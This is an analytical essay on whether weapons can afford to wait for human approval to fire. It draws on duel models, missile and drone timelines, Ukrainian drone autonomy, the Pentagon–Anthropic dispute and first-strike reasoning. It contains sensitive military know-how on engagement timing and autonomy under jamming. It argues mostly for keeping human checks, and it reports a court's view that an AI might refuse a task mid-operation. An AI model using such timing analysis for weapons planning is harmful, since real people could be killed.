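| B, by 5 seconds | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| B, by 20 seconds | 7% | 4% | 3 |

Waiting for approval does the most harm when the two sides could fire within a few seconds of each other. A has time to ask if it could fire well before B. If B could fire well before A, then A has usually lost already, and a faster decision would rarely save it. An army that loses because the enemy keeps seeing it first will therefore gain little by removing its operators from the decision to fire.

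Waiting during A's lead uses up time when A could shoot without being shot at, so its effect depends on A's kill rate. The effect is again small when the kill rate is low. With both kill rates at 0.01, a 20-second lead gives A a 59 percent chance of winning, and a five-second wait for approval reduces it to 57 percent.

A force that knows only its average detection lead could badly underestimate how much an approval rule will reduce its chance of winning. Suppose the lead averages 20 seconds but varies widely, with many short leads and a few very long ones. If it follows the random distribution in one of Ancker's examples, A wins 83 percent of the time without approval and 74 percent with a five-second wait. The wait now lowers A's chance of winning by about ten points instead of four, because in some fights the lead is shorter than the wait.

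The formula for a fixed lead also assumes that B can't reply for the full L seconds, but the first shot often gives A away. Ancker also models this case: the side that sights the other first gets one round, which either kills the enemy or alerts it. If that round kills half the time and the sides are otherwise equal, A wins half the fights immediately and half of the rest, for a total of 75 percent. Waiting doesn't change that figure as long as A fires before B notices A. The German gunners who let 15 Shermans approach for about five minutes were in roughly this position.

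### When it pays to hold fire

So far, each round has had the same chance of killing no matter when a side fires it. When two sides are approaching each other, their accuracy usually improves with time, so the first possible shot may be a poor one.

Game theorists study the effect of delaying a shot with a model in which two duelists, each with one bullet, walk toward each other. Kurisu defines the duel as "noisy" if each player hears the other's shot as soon as the gun fires. If one duelist fires and misses, the other then knows he can safely wait until he is close enough to be certain of hitting.

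*Duel*, a worked solution to the problem, explains that the best time for two equally good shots to fire is when each has a 50 percent chance of hitting. A duelist who fires at 40 percent wins only 40 percent of the time. If he plans to wait until 60 percent, his opponent can fire just before him, with an almost 60 percent chance of hitting.

If the duelists differ in skill, the best moment to fire is as soon as their two hit chances add up to one. *Two-Person Stochastic Duel with Energy Fuel Constraint Ammo* (2023) writes this rule as P_a(t) + P_b(t) ≥ 1. Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of hitting and B has a 70 percent chance. A wins 30 percent of the time if it fires, and also 30 percent of the time if it lets B fire, because B misses that often. Before that moment, A does better by waiting, and after it, by firing. The same reasoning applies to B, so the better and worse shooters should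 fire at the same moment, as Aldous and Bruss (2023) also find in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*.

*Learning Optimal Strategies in a Duel Game* (2024) includes an example in which two duelists start six steps apart and take turns either shooting or moving one step closer. The second player is the better shot. His chance of hitting, and so of winning, is 45 percent if he shoots at his first opportunity, five steps away, and 58 percent if he shoots from three steps, his best choice. He is certain to hit from one step, but if he waits for that shot, the other player shoots first from two steps away and hits half the time, so his chance of winning is 50 percent. In this example, shooting too early lowers his chance of winning more than waiting too long does.

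When a shot becomes more likely to hit as the range closes, holding fire can be an advantage, and it leaves time to ask a person for approval. If two boats close on each other for 60 seconds, each with one missile whose chance of hitting rises steadily from zero to 100 percent, the best moment to fire is after 30 seconds. A boat that requests permission at the start can wait up to 30 seconds for an answer without reducing its chance of winning. A boat whose weapon fires automatically after ten seconds hits 17 percent of the time and otherwise loses.

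But the crew has to ask early enough. If it asks only at the best moment to fire and waits five seconds for an answer, the enemy can hold off until just before the 35th second and fire with a 58 percent chance of hitting. That leaves the waiting boat with a 42 percent chance instead of 50 percent. The permission also has to let the crew or the weapon choose when to fire. If an operator can only order "fire now" and does so after ten seconds, the crew loses the advantage of having asked early.

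More ammunition shortens the time a side can wait without hurting its chances, because a miss is no longer fatal. According to *Duel*, if one side has m bullets and the other has n, the first shot should come when the hit chance reaches 1/(m + n). With five missiles on each boat, that is 10 percent, which the boats reach after six seconds. A five-second approval just fits within that time if the crew asks immediately and the approval covers all five missiles. If every missile needs its own approval, there isn't enough time, because the best moment for the next shot comes less than a second after the first miss.

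The rule also requires each side to know how accurate the enemy is. In *Learning Optimal Strategies in a Duel Game*, simulated players who started without this knowledge often needed hundreds or thousands of duels to learn the right distance to fire from. Real crews don't get that many attempts, and a crew that overestimates the enemy's accuracy will shoot too soon.

Holding fire is not always best, even in theory. *Games of Timing with Detection Uncertainty and Numerical Estimates* (Bednarz, Muench and colleagues, 2019), a study by U.S. Army researchers and a mathematician at the London School of Economics, models a vehicle trying to cross a stretch of ground and an opponent trying to stop it with an obstacle. Neither side knows whether the other has acted (a "silent" duel), and the vehicle's side can't act until it has detected its opponent. In the main example, the vehicle's side does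 best to act as soon as it detects its opponent, so any wait for approval would delay its best move. With one number in the payoffs changed, its best plan was to hold off until at least 56 percent of the way through the duel, even if it detected its opponent earlier. A force would need to know which situation it was in to judge whether waiting would put it at a disadvantage.

### Several enemies, cover and retreat

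Real fights rarely involve just two sides who must shoot until one dies, and the differences don't all point the same way.

More enemies make the wait more dangerous. If each enemy has a kill rate of 0.1 per second, A's chance of surviving five seconds falls from 61 percent against one enemy to 22 percent against three. Approval may also take longer if one operator has to review the targets one at a time. In the meantime, A's side may have to fire several weapons at the one approved target. Ancker found that, in a simple two-against-two duel, attacking separate enemies was better than concentrating on one.

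Cover, by contrast, makes waiting less dangerous. If A can wait behind a ridge, the enemy's kill rate is close to zero, and so is the danger. The formulas apply the full kill rate from the moment the enemy starts shooting, although a vehicle can reverse into a ditch while its crew asks for permission. The enemy can also use the delay to hide, in which case A survives but loses the target.

Either side may also withdraw. If B appears for only ten seconds before it drives away, waiting uses up much of the time A has to shoot. With kill rates of 0.1, A kills B in 43 percent of such encounters if it fires at once and in 19 percent if it waits five seconds. But the share of encounters that both sides survive rises from 14 to 22 percent, and whether mutual survival counts as a failure depends on the mission. A convoy that only needs to get past has succeeded, while a battery protecting a city may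 have let an attacker through.

Duel models also handle detection poorly. They long left it out, according to *Explicit modeling of detection within a stochastic duel* (1993), so analysts had to build a new model for each tactical situation. Even models that give one side a detection lead usually fix that lead before the shooting starts. In a real fight, A's shot at B may reveal A to two other enemies who had not seen it, so A may end up worse off even if it kills B quickly.

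The formulas also assume B is an enemy, so a weapon that destroys a friendly vehicle in half a second scores as a quick win.

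## Is there time to ask a human?

The duel formulas show how a wait of five or 20 seconds affects a shooter's chances, but not how long approval takes in practice or how many seconds a real attack leaves for it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, argues in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that enemy systems can decide in microseconds, while "human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days."

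If he is right, almost no weapon in combat has time to wait for human approval. But he compares a single step inside a computer with everything an army does before it strikes, and he gives no measurements. He also sells autonomous drones, although a pilot still picks their targets.

### Where the time goes

An approval delay has up to five parts. The table gives rough estimates of their lengths, which vary a great deal with the weapon and the force.

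| Part of the delay | Rough length | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an image to the operator | Under a second on a good link, several seconds on a poor one | A faster link, a smaller image |
| Noticing it and reacting | A quarter of a second to about a second | Very little, apart from practice and early warning |
| Understanding the scene | A second to many minutes | Earlier detection, better cameras, software that marks likely targets |
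| Asking a superior | Seconds to hours | Delegating the decision beforehand |
| Sending the answer back | Under a second | Little left to gain |

The time it takes to send the image depends mostly on bandwidth. A one-megabyte picture takes eight seconds over a link that carries one megabit per second, and less than half a second over one that carries 20. A high-orbit communications satellite adds about a quarter of a second each way. But forces can't always use their best link. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that units in Ukraine have lowered the resolution of the images their drones transmit, to avoid detection.

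People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and armed people who have to make a choice take longer. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (2011), Blair, Pollock and colleagues had police officers aim at a volunteer who held a gun pointed elsewhere and who then either surrendered or tried to shoot. On average, the officers fired 0.39 seconds after the volunteer began to move, and the volunteers took 0.38 seconds to fire. An operator who is looking at another screen when a request for approval arrives will be slower than these officers, who were already aiming at one person and watching for one movement.

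Understanding the scene usually takes longer than reacting, and technology can give people more time to do it. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, software on Ukrainian drones once recognized targets at 300 meters and now does so at an average of one kilometer in combat. A drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour covers 300 meters in 18 seconds and a kilometer in a minute, so the longer range gives the pilot 42 more seconds to judge the target, though the same software might also replace the pilot's judgment.

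Asking a superior probably accounts for most of the hours and days Azhnyuk describes. Faster computers do little to shorten the wait, because the superior may be asleep, in a meeting or waiting for a lawyer. But a headquarters willing to let a machine fire without asking could also let the operator fire without asking, which would save nearly all of that time.

An operator who is already watching, has the authority to decide and sees an obvious target over a good link might answer in about three seconds. The answer may take half an hour if the operator has to work out whose vehicle is on the screen and then call headquarters.

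### A missile skimming the sea

Warships provide the standard example of combat too fast for people. A missile that flies just above the waves stays below the radar's horizon until it is close. In ordinary weather, the distance at which a ship's radar can first detect it is roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in meters. With the antenna at 20 meters and the missile at five, d is about 28 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 92 seconds. One flying at 1,000 meters per second needs 28.

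The crew doesn't get all of this time. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship's system needs ten seconds to build a reliable track, the crew wants to destroy the missile at least five kilometers away, and the ship's interceptor averages 750 meters per second.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 seconds | 28 seconds |
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 75 seconds | 23 seconds |
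| Left after 10 seconds of tracking | 65 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Left after the interceptor's 7-second flight | 59 seconds | 6 seconds |

An officer at a console has almost a minute to respond to the slower missile, enough to check the track and speak to the captain. If the missile is the faster one, an officer authorized to fire can still press the button in time, but can't consult anyone.

The crew would also like time to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses. If it takes three seconds to see whether the first has hit, the time the officer has to decide against the slower missile falls from 59 seconds to 45. Against the faster missile, the ship would need about 17 more seconds for a second attempt even if it fired the first interceptor automatically, so it has to launch two at once.

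Several missiles arriving together are harder to handle. If four fast ones cross the horizon at once and each approval takes three seconds, the officer can approve shots at only two before the six seconds run out. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the U.S. directive on autonomous weapons, told Schneider that operators usually solve this by switching the Phalanx gun to automatic mode when too many missiles are coming in. A gun that can hit a missile only in the last 1.5 kilometers has five seconds to stop the slower type and one and a half to stop the faster, so the crew has to decide in advance whether to switch. Some crews have decided too late and others too early, with deadly results.

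Detecting the missile earlier gains far more time than eliminating a three-second approval. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters could detect either missile from about 235 kilometers, a distance the slower one covers in 13 minutes and the faster one in almost four. If the aircraft can pass its track to the ship, the captain can approve the shot before the missile rises over the ship's horizon.

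### Rockets and drones over a base

A rocket fired from five kilometers away at an average of 300 meters per second lands in about 17 seconds. After allowing for tracking and the interceptor's flight, a crew might have five seconds or fewer to decide whether to fire. But identifying a threat is much simpler than with an aircraft, because radar can calculate where the rocket will land, and a rocket headed for the barracks is a threat whoever fired it. A commander can therefore sensibly approve all such interceptions in advance.

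Small drones are slower. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, says that a drone 300 meters away and moving at 60 kilometers an hour is nearly impossible to hit with an assault rifle. That drone could reach him in 18 seconds. The fuel depot's radar detects drones at two kilometers, which gives its crew two minutes at that speed. That is ample time to approve one shot, and probably enough to call the neighboring unit and ask whether the drone is theirs.

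A swarm uses up those two minutes quickly. If 200 drones arrive together and each approval takes three seconds, one operator needs ten minutes to approve all the targets. But a laser that takes four seconds to burn through a drone can destroy at most 30 in two minutes, and its operator can approve the next target while the laser is still working on the last, so approval delays only the first shot, by three seconds. With ten such lasers, one operator could not approve targets fast enough, and the base would need more operators, one approval for the whole swarm or an automatic mode.

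Automation can also speed up other steps. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* mentions the Bullfrog, which the U.S. Marine Corps selected in July 2026. The system detects and tracks drones and aims a gun at them automatically. That helps a marine who can't hit a small drone by hand, even if he has to approve the shot.

### Tanks and infantry

Ground combat has no equivalent of the radar horizon to limit the time available for a decision. The tank fights of 1944–45 ranged from ambushes that left minutes to decide to sudden encounters that left almost no time. Asking for approval is hardly an issue in a crewed tank, because the commander who decides sits near the gunner. It becomes an issue when the vehicle is uncrewed and its operator is some distance away.

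Against an evenly matched enemy with a kill rate of 0.1 per second, a three-second approval reduces the vehicle's chance of winning from 50 percent to 37. Inside a building, where a kill rate of one per second is more realistic, the same delay reduces it to between 2 and 3 percent. The police experiment also suggests that waiting is dangerous, since officers who waited for the other person to move barely tied with them, even with no radio link to add delay. A remote-controlled robot that meets a rifleman in a corridor is unlikely to survive if it has to wait for approval, but its operator is likely to survive, and the force may accept losing the robot.

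Armed robots have fought under remote control. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS reports that the attack destroyed the positions and that people operated the robots manually by remote control. But this was one planned attack on known positions, so it can't show how such robots would do in a chance encounter.

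### Drones over the front line and planned strikes

A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, usually allows more time for human approval. Most of its targets can't shoot back effectively, so waiting mainly risks losing the target. Molloy also describes drones that land, watch a road and take off again when a vehicle appears. Their pilots may wait a long time and then have less than a minute to act.

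Opportunities to strike artillery are similarly brief. In June 2023, a Ukrainian rocket launcher near Avdiivka had just finished firing when a Russian missile struck nearby and a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, chased the truck. The crew jumped out, and the Lancet narrowly missed. Molloy writes that such attacks have taught Ukrainian gunners to fire and move off immediately. If a launcher needs a minute or two to get away, an attacker who spends three seconds getting approval would seldom lose the target, but one who has to call headquarters might.

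Planned strikes on buildings, bridges or depots allow hours or days for human approval because the enemy imposes no shorter deadline, but the attacker can create one by processing many targets a day. Steckler reports that the U.S. military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software raised this to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude to the targeting system raised it to 5,000. One person reviewing 5,000 targets around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each.

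A target can be processed without being struck. U.S. forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, which would give a single reviewer working around the clock about four minutes per target. If that is too short, a military can assign more reviewers or attack fewer targets, but a ship's captain can't slow an incoming missile to get more time to decide.

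### When the link is cut

Jamming is a different problem from slowness, because a weapon that needs permission can't get it over a dead radio link, however fast the operator is. In the duel formula, T becomes infinite and the weapon's chance of winning becomes zero.

Both sides in Ukraine have put more autonomy into their drones mainly because a drone can lose contact with its pilot before it reaches the target. Russia and Ukraine have been working on drones that memorize a target's image since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and Ukraine wanted them because its drones kept losing the signal on the way. A pilot interviewed in Pavlov and Hunder's *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said he could not possibly have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometers away without AI help.

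NPR watched a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. A pilot flew it with a control stick, found a car on a dirt road and selected it. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the stick, and the drone followed the moving car by itself. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 meters, or 30 seconds at 60 kilometers an hour. The pilot has already approved the target by then, so jamming during those 30 seconds can't block his approval, but it can stop him from calling off the attack if, for example, a civilian walks up to the car.

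CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers and found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It describes this as three to four times the success rate, although its ranges allow for 3.5 to eight times. Units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which is roughly what the percentages imply. The aim is not very precise, and crews may accept a hit within a "reasonable radius".

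The gain in these figures comes from software that lets the weapon continue after losing the link and reduces the skill needed to fly the final approach. A person chooses the target with or without the software, and CSIS found that engagement decisions remained with people. The figures therefore don't show that taking the human out makes a weapon several times more effective, though supporters of autonomous weapons could cite them as proof of that.

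More recent evidence fits this. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a Ukrainian government trial in which seven manufacturers had to fly a drone two kilometers, lock onto a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters and strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six hit it at least twice in three attempts. The ministry also reported that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but didn't give the starting number. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the technology spread through short-range drones in 2025 and by spring 2026 had reached larger drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front.

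Steckler, writing in August 2026, found that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a crew. Cheap drones can't carry much computing power, and he reports that the best object-detection software that fits on them performs about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. It also has trouble telling a working vehicle from a wrecked one.

A cable makes a drone's link to its pilot immune to jamming without giving the drone any more autonomy. Many drones now trail a hair-thin optical fiber that lets the pilot see and steer until impact. Molloy gives their usual range in January 2026 as 15 to 25 kilometers and cites later reports of 40 to 50. The spool reduces the weight of explosives the drone can carry, and the fiber catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

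A drone that flies hundreds of kilometers through jamming cannot use a cable or rely on a pilot to lock onto the target at close range. The operator can send it to search an area, but that means approving an area instead of a target. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometers alone could malfunction on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. In 24 Канал's *Украина достает российский тыл, а Кремль теряет контроль*, the Russian opposition journalist Michael Naki says that Russian drones in Ukrainian cities already look for any target until their fuel runs out if they lose their link and navigation. He cites analysts who find that the drones' software produces very many false matches. His account is second-hand, but designers do have to choose what a drone does when it loses its link. It can abandon the attack, continue to the target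 a person chose, or look for its own target, and only the last option removes the human's decision.

### Ninety seconds and a sleeping base

The best-known recent argument about whether there is time to ask a human came from a contract dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spent months negotiating with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over how the military could use its AI. He told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, that he had tested the company's restrictions with hypothetical attacks.

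In one scenario, a barrage of hypersonic missiles is approaching and the United States has 90 seconds to act. Michael said there might be a safe way to destroy the missiles that no human could carry out. He connected this to Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would place some of its weapons in orbit. In the other scenario, hundreds of drones descend on a base while the soldiers sleep at night, and an AI-guided laser could shoot them down.

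Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions case by case, and that he objected because he couldn't foresee every exception the military might need over the next 20 years. He wanted permission for all lawful uses. He also said the company suggested he call whenever he needed another exception, a claim Anthropic has called "patently false". In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described the hypersonic case as low risk because the weapon would be in space and shooting at something that was attacking.

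In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. But he argued that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that they needed safeguards that did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

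Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, 2026. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The dispute then went to court, and a California court ruled for Anthropic on one designation in August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has challenged that decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result.

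Michael's scenarios are weaker evidence against human approval than they appear. A ship has about 90 seconds to respond to the slower sea-skimming missile, and a duty officer can authorize a response in a few seconds. No officer could tell warheads from decoys by eye or match a weapon to each warhead, but computers can do both before or after a person approves. Whether the officer has time depends on how many of the 90 seconds the interceptors need to reach their targets, which Michael does not say. Most of the soldiers at the base may be asleep, but someone on watch can approve the laser's fire against the whole swarm or turn on its automatic mode.

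Both scenarios are also defensive, and in both the weapon shoots at objects. U.S. policy already allows supervised automatic weapons that protect a base this way. Michael has a point about wording, since Amodei describes a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets with no human in the loop, which could cover a base's anti-drone laser. Horowitz also complains that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. But an exception for shooting down missiles and drones would fix the wording problem. That exception would not justify letting a weapon search a town for enemy soldiers, where the time limits are different and a mistake kills people.

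The large language models in dispute might have been too slow anyway. Horowitz thinks Anthropic was right that they were not ready for autonomous weapons, and says that, as far as he knows, the Pentagon wasn't trying to use them that way. An autonomous weapon has to work without a data link, so it can't rely on a model in a distant data center. Steckler found that reasoning models running on a drone's own hardware take far longer to reach a decision than combat allows.

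## Must one side stop waiting if the other does?

Emil Michael's scenarios concern attacks that leave little time to respond. A broader argument for dropping human approval is that if the enemy lets machines decide, a force that still asks people will be slower at every step. Paul Scharre's *The Terminator Dilemma* quotes an early version from Robert Work, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

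The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, as saying in 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He would let people supervise the machine, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene. By July 2026, he had left office and qualified this view. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports him saying that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, but that "you got to be confident of that".

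A British defense official has also made this argument, telling the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the ...", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026), a Greek business newspaper, attributes a similar remark to Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister. Carns wanted to be able to remove the human when necessary, and said this didn't conflict with government policy.

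An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, makes the case most fully. It argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and make sense of a situation almost to zero, but the whole process still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An enemy that removes the person can act many times before the slower side responds once. The article adds that waiting provides no safety if the person can't really check the machine's work.

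Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, professors at West Point, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* that the states investing most in autonomous weapons are unlikely to join a ban. They say states that did join, or that held back voluntarily, would give up speed and accuracy that could decide a war.

The Cipher Brief article limits its claim to decisions in which the difference in speed is decisive, and it says the evidence needed to trust most autonomous systems doesn't exist yet. It gives figures for computer security but no comparable ones for weapons. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026, so a defender who takes a day to approve a repair may be too late.

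### What Russia and China are known to do

The British official was predicting what adversaries will do. There is less evidence of what they do now.

Russia has gone some way toward letting software choose targets. Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that its Lancet drones have advanced equipment for finding targets on their own, though it is unclear how much people are involved in the final decision. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 as the first documented case of a fully autonomous drone killing civilians. This appears to be the strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. If so, Russia let a machine make the final choice, but people had chosen the location. The strike also doesn't show an advantage in speed, since nobody at the gas station was about to shoot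 back.

Ukraine also has a drone, the Saker Scout, that can recognize and attack types of military target that people have specified beforehand. Semafor reports that Ukrainian drones increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts off their pilots. Both countries do this mainly because of jamming, not because operators are too slow.

Most of the evidence on China concerns doctrine rather than weapons in service. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, writes that China's push to shorten decision cycles beyond human reaction times has sharpened American fears that hesitation is a liability. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Neither Filler's account nor that agreement establishes whether the crew of a Chinese destroyer must approve each missile it fires.

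### The simulations of 2020

The best-known experimental support for the competitive argument comes from SESU (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit), a program run by the U.S. Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots. Given a mission, the swarms could organize themselves and recognize and attack targets. Real soldiers commanded the simulated robots.

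One of the program's experts told an Army conference in 2020 that the soldiers "constantly want to interrupt" the swarms, according to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*. He said that sending a picture of the target and waiting for a person to look at it and press a button was "an eternity at machine speed", and that slowing the AI to human speed meant losing.

The conference rules barred reporters from naming the expert, and the article doesn't report losses, win rates, the number of runs or the length of the delay. It also mentions no comparison between swarms that soldiers interrupted and swarms they left alone. The expert's remarks therefore establish that soldiers interfered, but not how much this hurt their performance.

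The simulated world was also "radically simplified", and the article notes that AI could not yet do the same in the real world. In a simulation, software can mistake a tractor for a tank only if the programmers allow for that error. Otherwise, having a soldier check each target only adds delay, because there are no mistakes to catch.

Approving a swarm's shots is also only one way of interrupting it. A commander can require approval to fire and still let the robots choose their own routes and formations. This addresses another complaint made at the conference, that people who constantly direct an AI will confine it to tactics people can think of.

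A tabletop game from the same year did compare types of control. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) had players fight company-sized battles between American and Russian forces, under rules that included jamming. The remotely operated combat vehicles had clear disadvantages that an enemy could easily exploit, and players often used them as bait. This supports the complaint about distant operators. But the remotely operated vehicles did worse than both crewed and fully autonomous ones, and a person also decides when to fire in a crewed vehicle, so the disadvantage seems to come from the distance between the person and the gun. The study consisted of only two games, one of them a baseline, which is too few to show how large the disadvantage is.

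### Later experiments with numbers

The U.S. Air Force has since published figures from a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and military staff worked on the same planning problems.

| Experiment | Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 8 seconds, 10 plans | About 16 minutes, 3 plans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan responses to varied military problems | Under a minute, 97% of plans workable (best tool) | About 19 minutes, 48% workable |

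The figures for DASH 2 come from a Space Force general quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He also said that some of the software's plans were unworkable, such as one that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, and that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future. Henley (2025) reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, that the machines produced 30 times as many options as people did, but the general's figures work out to about three times as many.

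The DASH 3 results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) are more impressive because the best software was more accurate as well as faster. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge explained some of the gap between the software and the human planners. The organizers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data in advance. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and drawing up these plans is only one of 13 steps toward an order that a force can carry out.

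Even if the figures are accurate, nearly all of the time saved comes before anyone asks for permission. Suppose the software takes one minute to produce a plan and an officer takes two more to check it, so the force needs three minutes instead of 19. An enemy that skips the check needs only one minute, which may matter, but an army that automates its planning and keeps the officer still gains 16 of the 18 minutes available. Neither experiment had an enemy shooting back, so they could not show how many losses the other two minutes would cause.

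### How bad can a faster enemy be?

In a fight over a single shot, the ratio of machine speed to human speed is a misleading measure of the machine's advantage, which depends on the difference in seconds. The Cipher Brief article relies on the ratio when it says that orders of magnitude separate the two speeds and that the gap is growing. A person who approves in three seconds is a thousand times slower than a machine that takes three milliseconds and a million times slower than one that takes three microseconds, but the second machine fires less than three milliseconds sooner than the first. Once the enemy's decision time is close to zero, better computers can't meaningfully increase the disadvantage of the human's three-second delay.

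The delay adds up if a force needs many approvals one after another. Twenty approvals take a minute, and an enemy that needs none can use that minute to move, fire again and break contact. The competitive argument is strongest in this case, though one approval for the whole engagement would remove most of the delay.

Work asked about enemies who make faster but worse decisions. The duel formula gives a rough answer for two sides with the same weapons. One side must wait three seconds under fire for a single approval, while the other fires immediately but wastes some of its shots on decoys, wrecks and empty ground. If each side's kill rate would otherwise be one per second, the automatic side can waste 82 percent of its shots and still win half the time. With kill rates of 0.1 per second, it can waste 35 percent, and with 0.01, only 6 percent. A fast machine that wastes many shots therefore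 beats a slower, more accurate opponent in a corridor, but usually loses at long range. The calculation leaves out shots that hit the machine's own side.

The waiting side can also make up three seconds in other ways. A drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour covers 50 meters in that time, so a sensor that recognizes it 50 meters farther away gives the operator those three seconds back. Ukrainian recognition software has extended recognition range by 700 meters. Cover lowers the enemy's kill rate during the wait. Decoys may work especially well against a weapon that fires at whatever matches its target library, because no person is there to become suspicious after seeing several of them.

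An enemy that doesn't wait for approval can also buy better sensors and hide behind ridges, and it will then still be three seconds ahead. Removing the approval step also costs little, since it may take only a change of setting, but it allows wrong shots that a person would have stopped. The competitive argument can't be settled without knowing how many of those there are.

### If both sides stop waiting

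Suppose both sides have kill rates of 0.1 and see each other at the same moment. Each can either fire at once or wait three seconds for approval. The table shows A's chance of winning.

| | B waits | B fires at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50% | 37% |
| A fires at once | 63% | 50% |

Not waiting raises A's chance of winning by 13 percentage points, whatever B does. If B stops waiting, A is worse off, but A has no more to gain by following. So if avoiding wrong shots was a good enough reason to give up 13 points while B waited, it still is after B stops. The exception is if A can tolerate a 50 percent chance of winning but not a 37 percent chance, which is how many governments would see it.

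If both sides stop waiting, their odds return to 50 percent and neither has anyone checking its shots. Both would be better off keeping the check, provided it prevents enough mistakes to be worth having. But a promise to keep it is hard to verify, because an enemy can't see from outside whether a weapon is on its automatic setting.

Some precautions are worth taking even without an agreement. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a wargame that CNAS ran with Stanford's Hoover Institution about American and Chinese fleets of uncrewed vehicles in the Pacific. The expert participants concluded that the United States should take the lead on safety rules to avoid collisions and escalation, even if China didn't agree.

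The table covers only cases in which the two sides fight, but fear of the other side's speed may also help start the fight. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether mutual fear could lead two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. Each fears an attack, knows that the other fears one too, and knows that a frightened opponent is more likely to strike. He examined how these fears might multiply a small initial chance of attack into a large one.

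A larger first-shot advantage makes this worse. Suppose a government values peace at 10, winning a war at 8 and losing one at 0. If whoever strikes first wins 60 percent of the time, the government should strike only if it thinks the other side is more than 76 percent likely to attack. If the first striker wins 90 percent of the time, that threshold falls to 30 percent. The other government can make the same calculation, and knowing that its opponent would strike on weaker suspicion gives it another reason to strike.

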